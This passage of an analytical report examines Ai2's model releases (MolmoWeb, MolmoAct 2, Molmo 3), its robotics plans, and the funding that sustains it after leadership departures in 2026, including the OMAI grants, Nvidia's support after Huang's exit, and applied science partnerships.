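Ai2 released the weights, data and training code. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions used Alibaba's Qwen3 as their language model, and a third, with 7 billion, used Olmo. Only the Olmo version let outsiders inspect the language model's training data as well as the data Ai2 had added for vision.

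### MolmoWeb

Ai2 announced MolmoWeb on 24 March, in the same week that GeekWire reported Krishna's move. The agent completes tasks in a web browser, such as finding a product and adding it to a cart, by repeating a simple loop:

1. It receives the task, a screenshot, the page's address and title, and a list of its last ten actions.
2. It writes a short reason for its next step, followed by an action such as clicking at a particular spot, typing or scrolling.
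3. The browser carries out the action and returns a new screenshot.

MolmoWeb never reads a page's code, but much of its training data came from agents that read a text version of each page. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) explain in *MolmoWeb* that these agents ran mainly on Google's Gemini models and chose their actions based on the page's accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. The team saved a screenshot at each step and kept only the successful attempts. MolmoWeb then learned to choose the same actions from the screenshots alone.

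The training set included more than 100,000 of these synthetic attempts, about 36,000 human demonstrations, and over ten million smaller exercises in reading screenshots and finding buttons. Ai2 was less strict here than with Molmo 2 about keeping its data independent of proprietary models.

The 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb agent completed 78.2% of the tasks on WebVoyager, which covers popular sites, and 35.3% on the harder Online-Mind2Web. The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots* compares these results with 90.6% and 57.7% for an agent built on GPT-5. MolmoWeb was the best open agent of its size but well behind the leading commercial systems. Ai2 published the weights and data first, then added the training code and evaluation tools on 10 April in an update to *MolmoWeb* (2026).

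This release came out less than two weeks after staff learned that Ali Farhadi was leaving, so it is not evidence of recovery. Of the paper's 16 authors, only the last two listed, Krishna and Farhadi, are among the ten people GeekWire counted at Microsoft. Tanmay Gupta, the project lead, is not on that list. Ai2 had a good chance of keeping the group together.

### Robots

Ai2 was also working on robots before the departures. In August 2025, Lee, Fang and colleagues introduced the first MolmoAct, a model for controlling robots (*MolmoAct*, 2025). On 11 March 2026, a day before staff heard about Farhadi's departure, Ai2 released MolmoBot. Ai2's *Latest research* describes it as a set of models for handling objects that learned entirely in simulation and then worked on real robots.

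MolmoAct 2 followed on 5 May. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "clear the table", and produces movements for a robot's arms. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was built from two main parts.

The first part is Molmo2-ER, a version of Molmo 2 with extra training in judging distances, finding free space and matching objects across camera views. Specialized training can weaken a model's older skills, so the team trained it on the new material first and then on an equal mix of new and old material. Molmo2-ER averaged 63.8% on 13 tests of spatial reasoning, 17 points higher than Molmo 2, and scored higher than GPT-5 and Google's specialized robotics model on nine of them.

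The second part of MolmoAct 2 turns that understanding into motion. A language model produces one token at a time, which suits text better than smooth arm movements, so this part is a separate network. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a continuous movement, using information from every layer of Molmo2-ER.

A variant called MolmoAct2-Think also estimates the depth of the scene before it acts. The first MolmoAct estimated depth again for the whole image at every step, which made it slow. The new variant updates only the regions that have changed, so a robot washing a cup doesn't have to keep re-estimating the distance to the kitchen wall.

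Fang and colleagues found that MolmoAct 2 outperformed strong competing models, including the open-weight model π0.5, on seven benchmarks in simulation and on real robots. In its June newsletter, Ai2 (2026) reported that the model ran up to 37 times faster than its predecessor. Ai2 released the weights, training code and data, including 720 hours of recordings of people steering a pair of robot arms by remote control. These recordings were the largest open dataset of their kind.

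Farhadi and Krishna are also among this paper's last three authors, with Dieter Fox, who still leads the robotics team. Recording and checking so much robot data takes time, so most of the work was probably done before March. The names are an imperfect guide, however, because Krishna could keep writing papers with Ai2 staff through the University of Washington, where many of the other authors also work.

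MolmoMotion is harder to date. Given an instruction and a few points on an object, it predicts the path each point will take through 3D space. If the instruction is to open a drawer, the points might be on the drawer's handle. A robot could use these predictions to plan its movement. *MolmoMotion* (2026) describes a training set called MolmoMotion-1M and a benchmark for comparing predictions, and reports that the model significantly outperformed earlier methods. Ai2 released the model under a license that allows commercial use.

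The model handles only eight points at a time, too few to capture the shape of objects such as a folding cloth, and the team had not yet tested it controlling a real robot that could react to changes in the scene. The paper thanks Peter Clark, Fox and Noah Smith for their work on the public release. Ai2 therefore completed the release under its new leadership, but the research builds on Molmo 2 and may have begun much earlier.

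ToyBlocks, from November, is a simulator, not a model. Ai2 describes it as an open framework for studying how robots learn, with automatically generated tasks. A simulator like this lets researchers change one condition at a time, which is difficult with real robots because lighting, wear and object placement vary. Ai2 already had a larger collection of simulated indoor scenes, MolmoSpaces, and its *Research* page lists Krishna as an author of that work. ToyBlocks shows that Ai2 kept investing in simulation after Krishna left, but it is weaker evidence about the institute's ability to train models.

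### MolmoWeb 2

The December releases are better evidence about the current team. On 30 November, Ai2 promised four releases for that week, including a web agent and a multimodal model with new spatial abilities. It delivered both on time, after Olmicro and DR Tulu 2.

*Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced the agent on 2 December in three sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, with weights and training data. It does the same job as the first MolmoWeb, which only imitated successful attempts and so had little chance to learn from its own mistakes. Ai2 also trained MolmoWeb 2 through reinforcement learning on real websites, with another model judging each complete attempt.

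Most of the available figures come from Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of Ai2's announcement. On Online-Mind2Web, the largest MolmoWeb 2 model scored 75.3% and the smallest 60.3%, compared with 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. On WebVoyager, the largest scored 94.2%, slightly below GLM-5.3-Flash at 95.4%. In a separate test, the largest model refused 95.5% of harmful requests, which matters because the agent can fill in forms and buy things.

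The first MolmoWeb could reach 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web by keeping the best of four attempts at each task. The smallest new agent does about as well in a single attempt, with half as many parameters. Part of the gain may therefore be greater consistency on tasks the old agent could sometimes do.

The largest agent also seems to have learned new tasks. The first MolmoWeb succeeded in 35.3% of single attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded at least once in four attempts on 82% of them (1 − 0.647⁴). It reached only 60.5%, so some tasks were probably beyond it however often it tried. The largest new agent scored 75.3% in one attempt, which suggests that it can do some of those tasks. The comparison is rough because websites change and Ai2 used a newer model to judge the later results.

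Better training may not explain all of the improvement. Molmo 2 had no 27-billion-parameter version, so the largest agent must have started from another model. Local Model Watch's *Ai2's MolmoWeb2-9B* (2026) tags the middle-sized agent with the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. If Ai2 did build on Qwen3.5 directly, Alibaba deserves some of the credit for the improvement, and the web agents no longer depend on Ai2's vision models.

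### Molmo 3

Molmo 3 is the stronger evidence that the multimodal program continued after Krishna's departure. Like Molmo 2, it works with images and video, and it can also interpret how a scene is laid out in space.

In one of Ai2's demonstrations, a user asks how far three cats are from the camera. The model estimates that a cat on the floor is 3.2 meters away, one on a climbing frame is 3.5 and one on a bed in the next room is 5.7. Given three views of a room, it can find the same cat in two of them and report that something blocks the cat from view in the third. It can also identify which way a surface faces, outline an object, draw a 3D box around it, or show where to hold a kettle and which way to move it.

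Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes a model that points by selecting part of the image directly, whereas many models write coordinates as text. Ai2 had introduced this method in MolmoPoint on 18 March, so Molmo 3 is partly based on work from before the departures. The team extended the method to outlining whole objects. They also trained the model to estimate whether what a user asks for is in the image, which helps it avoid pointing at something that isn't there.

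Training had two stages. The first used single images to teach basic skills such as pointing and judging depth, and the second added video and sets of images, with 22.32 million distinct examples in all. These included Molmo 2's fine-tuning data, which helped preserve the older model's general abilities.

The team also built 11 new datasets and ran careful experiments on how to make them. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), reports three of the results:

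| Question | Preferred method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Should the team discard unreliable labels for the direction of surfaces? | 73.7 with only checked labels | 66.6 with lower-quality labels mixed in |
| Should people or a model label how to move an object? | 74.0 with labels from people | 50.5 with labels from a model |
| Should several questions about one scene share a training example? | 58.3 with questions combined | 56.0 with one question per example |

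The scores come from different tests, so only the two figures in each row are comparable. For the second result, Ai2 needed 552 annotators to produce about 141,000 labeled points. The third reduced computation because the model processed each set of images only once for several questions. The multimodal group evidently still has people who know which experiments are worth running.

The 4-billion-parameter Molmo 3 scored 83.6 on Ai2's test of depth estimation, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.0. MoGe-2, a specialized depth model, scored 63.9. The smaller Molmo 3 also scored 77.3 at estimating the distance between two points, compared with 36.3 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-27B. The larger Molmo 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 13 abilities that Ai2 compared. However, it scored 84.0 at outlining objects, compared with 92.2 for the specialized model SAM 3.

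These are excellent results for such small models, but they don't make Molmo 3 a better general model than GPT-6 Astra. Ai2 chose the 13 abilities and created 11 new benchmarks alongside the training data for similar tasks. A robot controller that Ai2 built on the smaller Molmo 3 only matched Qwen models of similar size on established tests, though it did better on tasks that demanded more spatial understanding.

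Ai2 promised the weights, training data and code. On release day, its *Molmo3* collection on Hugging Face held only the two sets of weights, and 智东西 noted the next day that the training code was not yet available. The delay is not very worrying, because the code for the first MolmoWeb came 17 days after the announcement.

More importantly, Molmo 3 has no version built on Olmo. Both sizes use Qwen3, so researchers can't trace the language model's knowledge back to its training data, which they could do with the Olmo version of Molmo 2. Molmo 3 is less open in this respect, though Ai2 may add an Olmo version later, perhaps when the next Olmo is ready.

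### The robotics plans for 2027

Ai2 now has separate tools for simulating scenes, generating tasks and training robots. It plans to extend its existing frameworks into a single open one during 2027, according to its job advertisement for a robotics program manager. The new framework would cover generating data, training models, evaluating them, and transferring what they learned in simulation to real hardware. Another team could then change one step, such as the training data, and see the effect on a real robot without connecting several incompatible systems.

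Fox's team also plans to develop robots for particular research tasks that require precision, and to test them on real hardware with outside scientific partners. The advertisement mentions collaborators from wet laboratories, where scientists handle liquids and biological samples, and lists experience in laboratory automation as an advantage. MolmoAct 2 had already been tried on some laboratory tasks. A robot that places a small tube in the right slot needs more accuracy than one that clears a table. A scientific partner can judge whether the result is useful.

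The team has also kept research aims that go beyond building laboratory equipment. It wants to learn how to connect fine control of a robot's hands with high-level reasoning, and what prevents current systems from becoming generally competent.

The plan will need computing power for simulation and model training. The program manager will have to reserve it before a shortage slows the work, and Ai2 would like someone who has divided limited capacity among competing teams. Robotics may therefore compete with Olmo for chips, even if each program has its own funding.

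### General-purpose models or robotics

The multimodal program has moved toward robotics and spatial understanding but has not given up general-purpose models. Molmo 3 still handles ordinary questions about images and video, and the program's work on operating a web browser is unrelated to robotics. But the results Ai2 emphasizes for Molmo 3 mostly concern distance, location and movement. Molmo 3 also uses the same generation of Qwen language models as Molmo 2, so its general knowledge and reasoning have probably improved much less than its spatial skills.

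The departures can't have started this shift, because MolmoAct, MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot all came earlier and Krishna worked on several of the robotics projects. This partly supports the view that Ai2 was already changing direction, but it doesn't show that Ai2 was retreating from ambitious model building. Robots need better vision models, and spatial understanding is itself a difficult research problem.

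So far the multimodal program has fared better than the language program. The main reason is probably that it lost few people besides its director, whereas the Olmo team lost much of its pre-training group.

Molmo is also easier to continue because it starts from a finished language model. The first stage of Molmo2-ER's training, for example, ran on 16 H100 chips, while Olmo 3 needed up to 1,024. Ai2 could therefore make Molmo 3 without replacing the pre-training specialists it had lost, so Molmo 3's success is not evidence that the institute can train another leading Olmo.

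## Ai2's grants, partnerships and applied science

Ai2 will need chips and money as well as people to train another leading Olmo model. Its largest publicly known source of chips and money is OMAI, a five-year project to build open models for science. Ai2 won the project seven months before Ali Farhadi left. Since the departures, Ai2 has also gained new support for climate modeling and new partners in medical research. Most of this newer support is restricted to particular applications, which makes it relevant to whether Ai2 is turning away from general-purpose models.

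### What OMAI promises

Ai2 (2025) announced on 14 August 2025 that it would receive $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. The NSF money comes from a research infrastructure program, which NSF describes as filling the gap between individual grants and large national facilities. The NSF award runs from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records.

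In return, Ai2 promised a series of multimodal language models that it will keep up to date with new scientific papers, along with software that lets scientists use and modify them. A materials scientist could train one of these models further on a laboratory's own measurements and ask it to suggest compounds worth making. NSF's first areas of work are new materials, protein function and the weaknesses of language models. The long-term plan is to offer the models as a free or cheap service, much like an online library of papers.

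These promises limit how far Ai2 could retreat from model building before 2030, because the grant pays for open models. The public summary of the award doesn't set a minimum size for them, but the industry analyst Jon Peddie reported that Ai2 will release them with their complete training data. A new Olmo would meet that description, but a model like Molmo 3 would not fully meet it, because it uses Alibaba's Qwen for its language component.

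Peddie put the first major model about 18 months into the project, or around February 2027. If the next Olmo is that model, it is still on time for OMAI, though a little late compared with earlier generations.

### Cash, equipment and the annual average

NSF's share is money, which it commits in installments. It had committed $18.1 million by November 2025. AI Analytics' *Research Infrastructure*, another copy of the award record, showed the same figure in June 2026, with an estimated total of $75 million. The departures therefore had no visible effect on the award in their first three months. At an average of $15 million a year, $18.1 million would last until about the end of October 2026, so NSF has probably had to decide on another installment since then. Spending may be uneven, though, and later installments presumably depend on NSF's own budget.

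Much of Nvidia's share seems to be equipment. Jack Wells's *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models* lists the company's HGX B300 computing systems and AI Enterprise software as part of the support. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes the $77 million as "technology, resources, and expertise". Ai2 calls it an investment, and there is no public breakdown into cash, hardware and software. The value of donated equipment also depends on whether Nvidia counts what Ai2 would pay for it or what it costs Nvidia to supply, since a server that would cost Ai2 $500,000 costs Nvidia much less.

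Ai2 can't spend OMAI's average of about $30 million a year as it likes.

| Source | Average per year | Limits on how Ai2 can use it |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $15.0 million | Only for OMAI, shared with research teams at four universities, and committed in stages |
| Nvidia | $15.4 million | At least partly chips and software, which can't pay salaries |
| Total | $30.4 million | |

Ai2 could not, for example, use OMAI's money to cover a shortfall in its wildlife conservation budget, or use Nvidia servers to match Microsoft salaries. But these limits matter less for Olmo than for Ai2's other programs, because computing is one of Olmo's largest costs and the one OMAI covers best.

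### OMAI's leaders

Noah Smith is OMAI's principal investigator and is responsible for the whole project. Hanna Hajishirzi was one of four co-principal investigators, each responsible for one university's part of the work. She was responsible for the University of Washington's part and kept her faculty post there when she joined Microsoft, so leaving Ai2 didn't automatically end her role in OMAI.

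In April 2026, Ai2 still listed her as a co-principal investigator on its project page, *NSF OMAI*. In May, it said that the University of Washington still had a co-principal investigator but didn't name them. It isn't clear whether she still holds the post or has been replaced. If she stayed, her move to Microsoft is a little less puzzling, because she didn't have to give up the project altogether. Ai2 would still have lost her daily work on Olmo.

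The other three co-principal investigators work at the University of Hawai'i at Hilo, the University of New Hampshire and the University of New Mexico, so Microsoft's recruitment in Seattle did not affect them directly. Ai2 also had a project manager and an operations manager in place in April. OMAI kept more of its formal leadership than the Olmo team did.

### The computing cluster

Ai2 brought OMAI's cluster online on 7 May 2026. Cirrascale Cloud Services manages the cluster, which is outside Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire. Ai2 uses it for large training runs and smaller experiments on language, multimodal and scientific models. Ai2 has not published the number of chips and has said only that the design prioritizes efficient, shared use over raw scale.

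Ai2 tested its Olmo-core 3 software on up to 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips, the type in the new cluster. If it ran the tests there, the cluster has at least that many.

Ai2 can't use the cluster only for final training runs, however. If experiments and failed runs again took 82% of the computing, as they did for Olmo 3, a year on 512 chips would leave about 66 days for finished models. At the speed Ai2 measured in its tests, that is just enough to train one model with as much computation as Marin's new 535-billion-parameter model. This assumes that nothing crashes and that the multimodal and science teams need none of the time. Under these assumptions, Ai2 could train a much stronger Olmo every year or so.

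Ai2 credits OMAI with several results from before the cluster existed, including Molmo 2 and Olmo Hybrid. The project page also lists Olmo 3, which came out only three months after the award and must have been well under way when the award was made. The list is therefore a poor guide to what the new money has made possible, and models that Ai2 began to train after May will be a better one.

In the May announcement, Ai2 also said that Olmo researchers had started asking scientists what they needed, so that the next models would be useful to them. Ai2 presented this as an addition to its general-purpose work. If this continues, building open models and doing applied science will become less distinct, at least for Olmo.

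### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Nvidia provides slightly more than half of OMAI's announced value. It has also been one of the strongest corporate supporters of open models, largely because of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When NSF announced OMAI, Huang said large, open models for American researchers would start the next industrial revolution.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after several days of reports about his personal conduct. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirmed that he was also leaving the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said in Nvidia's statement that he expected operations, commitments to customers and product plans to continue without interruption. That is mildly reassuring for Ai2, but commitments to customers don't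 clearly include a research project that Nvidia helps to fund.

Two days later, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicted in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia's generous funding for open models "will very likely dry up". Lambert sees open models as one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets, and expects Nvidia to focus on steadying the business and delivering orders over the next two years.

Lambert also acknowledges an argument for continued support. A few very large customers could design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. If many companies can build on open models, Nvidia has more potential customers and depends less on those few. Huang's exit doesn't change Nvidia's reason to support open models. But the benefit is distant and hard to measure, and an interim chief executive managing a crisis may not want to spend much on it.

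Lambert's forecast is about Nvidia's support for open models in general. OMAI is in a better position than a project still waiting for a decision, because Nvidia announced its $77 million in 2025 and the cluster was running six months before Huang left. How much of the $77 million Nvidia still has to deliver isn't public. If most of it was hardware, Ai2 already has the most valuable part. Nvidia could more easily cut software licenses, technical help and replacement chips, and it could even more easily decline to support a second project after 2030.

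The chip shortage also makes a working cluster more valuable. Lambert notes that even startups that run open models for customers are struggling to get enough chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity. If Nvidia stopped helping, Ai2 would probably struggle to rent a replacement cluster it could afford.

The dependence is more financial than technical. Google's engineers repeated the first stages of Olmo 3's training on Google's chips, and the Olmo team generated some of its training data on AMD chips. Ai2 could therefore move its work to other hardware with some effort, if someone else supplied the hardware.

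Chips alone may not be enough. Lambert agrees with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that developers of American open models lack talent more than money, because the best researchers work at a few leading companies or are spread across many startups. If Patel is right, replacing the people who went to Microsoft matters more to the next few generations of Olmo than any decision by Nvidia.

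### Climate modeling with Google

Google's support for climate modeling is the largest new grant to Ai2 since March among those with published values. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, will pay about $5 million over three years, and the grant comes with another $1.8 million in cloud credits, Bishop reported in GeekWire. The whole package is worth about $2.3 million a year. Ai2 plans to expand its climate team to do the work.

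The project starts from NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model that Google Research built. A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere into large boxes and uses equations to calculate how air and heat move between them. Clouds and storms are often smaller than a box, so the model approximates them. NeuralGCM keeps the equations for large-scale movement and uses a neural network for the smaller processes. In one benchmark it simulated a year of the global atmosphere in eight minutes on a single Google chip. At that speed, 50 years would take less than seven hours.

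Ai2 already had its own fast climate model, ACE. Ai2's *AI for the environment* says ACE learns from weather records or from the output of a conventional model. A later version ran one set of experiments about 100 times faster than the model it imitated. But a model trained to imitate another inherits its faults, and one trained only on past weather may fail in a climate warmer than any in its training data. NeuralGCM's neural network has a narrower role, so Ai2 hopes, but has not yet shown, that it will work better in new conditions.

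The new version, NeuralGCM+, will add an ocean and sea ice, which are essential for projections over decades because the ocean absorbs so much heat. Ai2 will check whether the model reproduces the regional temperatures and rainfall of the past 50 years more accurately than conventional models. It will also test the model on simulated climates warmer than those used in training. Ai2 plans to release the models and the methods for training them.

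Google Public Sector says Google Cloud helped Ai2 develop the computing platform on which it built its Olmo, Tülu and Molmo models while Farhadi was chief executive. The new grant has a narrower purpose, so Ai2 would need other funding for any work on language models.

### Cancer research with Providence Swedish

Ai2's partnership with the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle centers on AutoDiscovery, a system launched in February 2026 that looks for unexpected patterns in scientific data. AutoDiscovery starts with a dataset and proposes its own hypotheses, whereas most AI research tools start with a question from the user (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It then plans a test, writes and runs the code, interprets the statistics and uses the result to choose its next hypotheses.

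In breast cancer data, AutoDiscovery found signs of more immune activity than researchers expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type that affects about 48,000 Americans a year. Doctors had long thought that the immune system responded little to these tumors, which would make them poor candidates for immunotherapy.

A system that tests many hypotheses will find some patterns by chance. If it tested 1,000 false hypotheses and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 50 would pass, so the follow-up work matters more than the original finding. The team found the same pattern in a separate group of patients, then examined tumor samples in the lab and saw T-cells, a kind of immune cell, around the tumors. Ai2 (2026) concluded in its September newsletter that the disease deserves broader study for immunotherapy. Clinical trials would still have to show that the treatment helps patients.

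In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Providence Swedish would use AutoDiscovery on more of its cancer data. The system will run locally, so the hospital can analyze protected patient records without sending them elsewhere. GeekWire reported that researchers at the hospital will look for similar missed opportunities in other types of cancer.

AutoDiscovery was public before Ai2's staff learned of Farhadi's exit, and Ai2's interest in cancer goes back further. In April 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that it and Ai2 were committing $20 million to the Cancer AI Alliance, the group of cancer centers that Ai2 under Farhadi had chosen as an early test of its applied work. The Providence partnership continues Ai2's interest in cancer under new leadership.

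### Brain cells and CellOLMo

CellOLMo is the clearest example of Ai2 using its language models for a specific science. Ai2 and scientists at the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience nonprofit, plan to train a model on text and on data about which genes are active in individual brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. Ai2 describes the plan in *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, an advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher.

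The main question is whether written knowledge of biology helps a model analyze cells. The researcher will compare models trained on text and gene activity with models trained on gene activity alone. Both kinds will be tested on cells from brain donors who were not in the training data. Cells from the same person tend to resemble one another, so a model could otherwise score well by recognizing the donor. The tests will include identifying cell types and matching known patterns of which brain regions the disease damages first. Experts will also judge the model's plain-language answers.

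The advertisement suggests starting with an open model "such as OLMo". If the researcher uses Olmo, anyone can search its training data to check whether it includes a particular paper on Alzheimer's. This kind of applied work therefore gives Ai2 another reason to keep building Olmo.

CellOLMo also brings together two institutes that depend on the Fund for Science and Technology, so it may be easier to support than a general-purpose model. The project seems small so far, and the advertisement does not name its funder.

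### Asta, OlmoEarth and Hugging Face

Asta is Ai2's family of tools for scientific research. One of them, DataVoyager, lets researchers analyze data without advanced programming skills. WindPress' *Ai2 Launches Asta DataVoyager* quotes Farhadi at the tool's launch, so Asta was already part of the institute's plans under the old leadership. In October 2026, Ai2 released AstaBrief, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that writes scientific reports with citations.

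OlmoEarth is a family of models for satellite images. Version 1.3, also from October, produces *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarize what a place looks like from above. A forest's list should be more like another forest's than a parking lot's. A conservation group could use embeddings to find places that resemble a known patch of illegal clearing without training its own model. Ai2 has calculated embeddings for the whole planet, so users don't have to.

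Hugging Face, the website where Ai2 publishes most of its models and data, helps open models more than applied science. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, and removing the usual limits on download speed. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 64,000 gigabytes. The optimizer state needed to resume training would add several times as much. The free storage makes it much easier for Ai2 to keep publishing complete records of how it trains its models.

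### The balance between models and applications

Whether Ai2's news suggests a turn toward applied science depends heavily on which weeks one counts. Of the nine items that Ai2 posted on its news page from late August to November, five were about cancer, climate, satellite images or tools for scientists, and only two were mainly about language models. If the four model releases in the week of 30 November are included, applied science accounts for five of 13 items.

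Where Ai2's backers have published figures, more of the money goes to open models than to applications. OMAI, whose main purpose is to build open models, is worth 22 times as much as the Google package. But this comparison leaves out the Fund for Science and Technology. If the fund now pays mostly for applications, the institute as a whole could be shifting toward them even while OMAI keeps Olmo going.

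Ai2's applied work on cancer, climate and tools for scientists began before the March 2026 departures. Ai2 seems to be putting more effort into finding outside partners. Its job advertisement for a Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation, refers to a "reinvigorated partnerships function" and lists experience in health and biosciences as an advantage.

The new manager will judge a possible partnership partly by whether it "unlocks funding for a roadmap we already want to pursue". This suggests that Ai2 wants to choose its own direction and then find funding for it. That is harder when the main funder reviews individual proposals, because researchers learn which ideas attract money and may propose more of them. Any such drift would be too gradual to see clearly in a year of announcements.

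### Funding after 2026

Bill Hilf said Ai2's programs were fully funded, but his assurance covered only 2026, which is almost over. The table shows the support publicly known to continue after that.

| Backer | Announced value | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $75 million, of which it had committed $18.1 million by June 2026 | To July 2030 | OMAI |
| Nvidia | $77 million, at least partly in equipment | Delivery schedule not public | OMAI |
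| Google | About $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits | Three years from November 2026 | Climate modeling |
| Fund for Science and Technology | Not public | Depends on proposals | Not public |

Spread evenly, OMAI and the Google package come to about $33 million a year, a third of the $100 million Ai2 had in 2022. Without Nvidia's contribution and Google's cloud credits, the total is about $17 million, and some of that goes to the universities. An institute with around 200 staff would need much more, and most of it would probably have to come from the Fund for Science and Technology.

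Ai2's hiring is a modest sign of confidence. Besides the CellOLMo researcher, it has advertised for a robotics manager with goals for 2027 and a partnerships manager with a base salary of up to $250,000. An institute expecting a sudden loss of income would be unlikely to create such posts, though restricted grants may pay for some of them.

Olmo is better protected than most of Ai2's programs, because OMAI provides computing for it and commits Ai2 to building open models until 2030. Funding for salaries is less certain. NSF's money can pay some of the people who work on OMAI, but Ai2 would probably need support from its main backer to rebuild a large pre-training team and keep its members when companies offer them higher pay.
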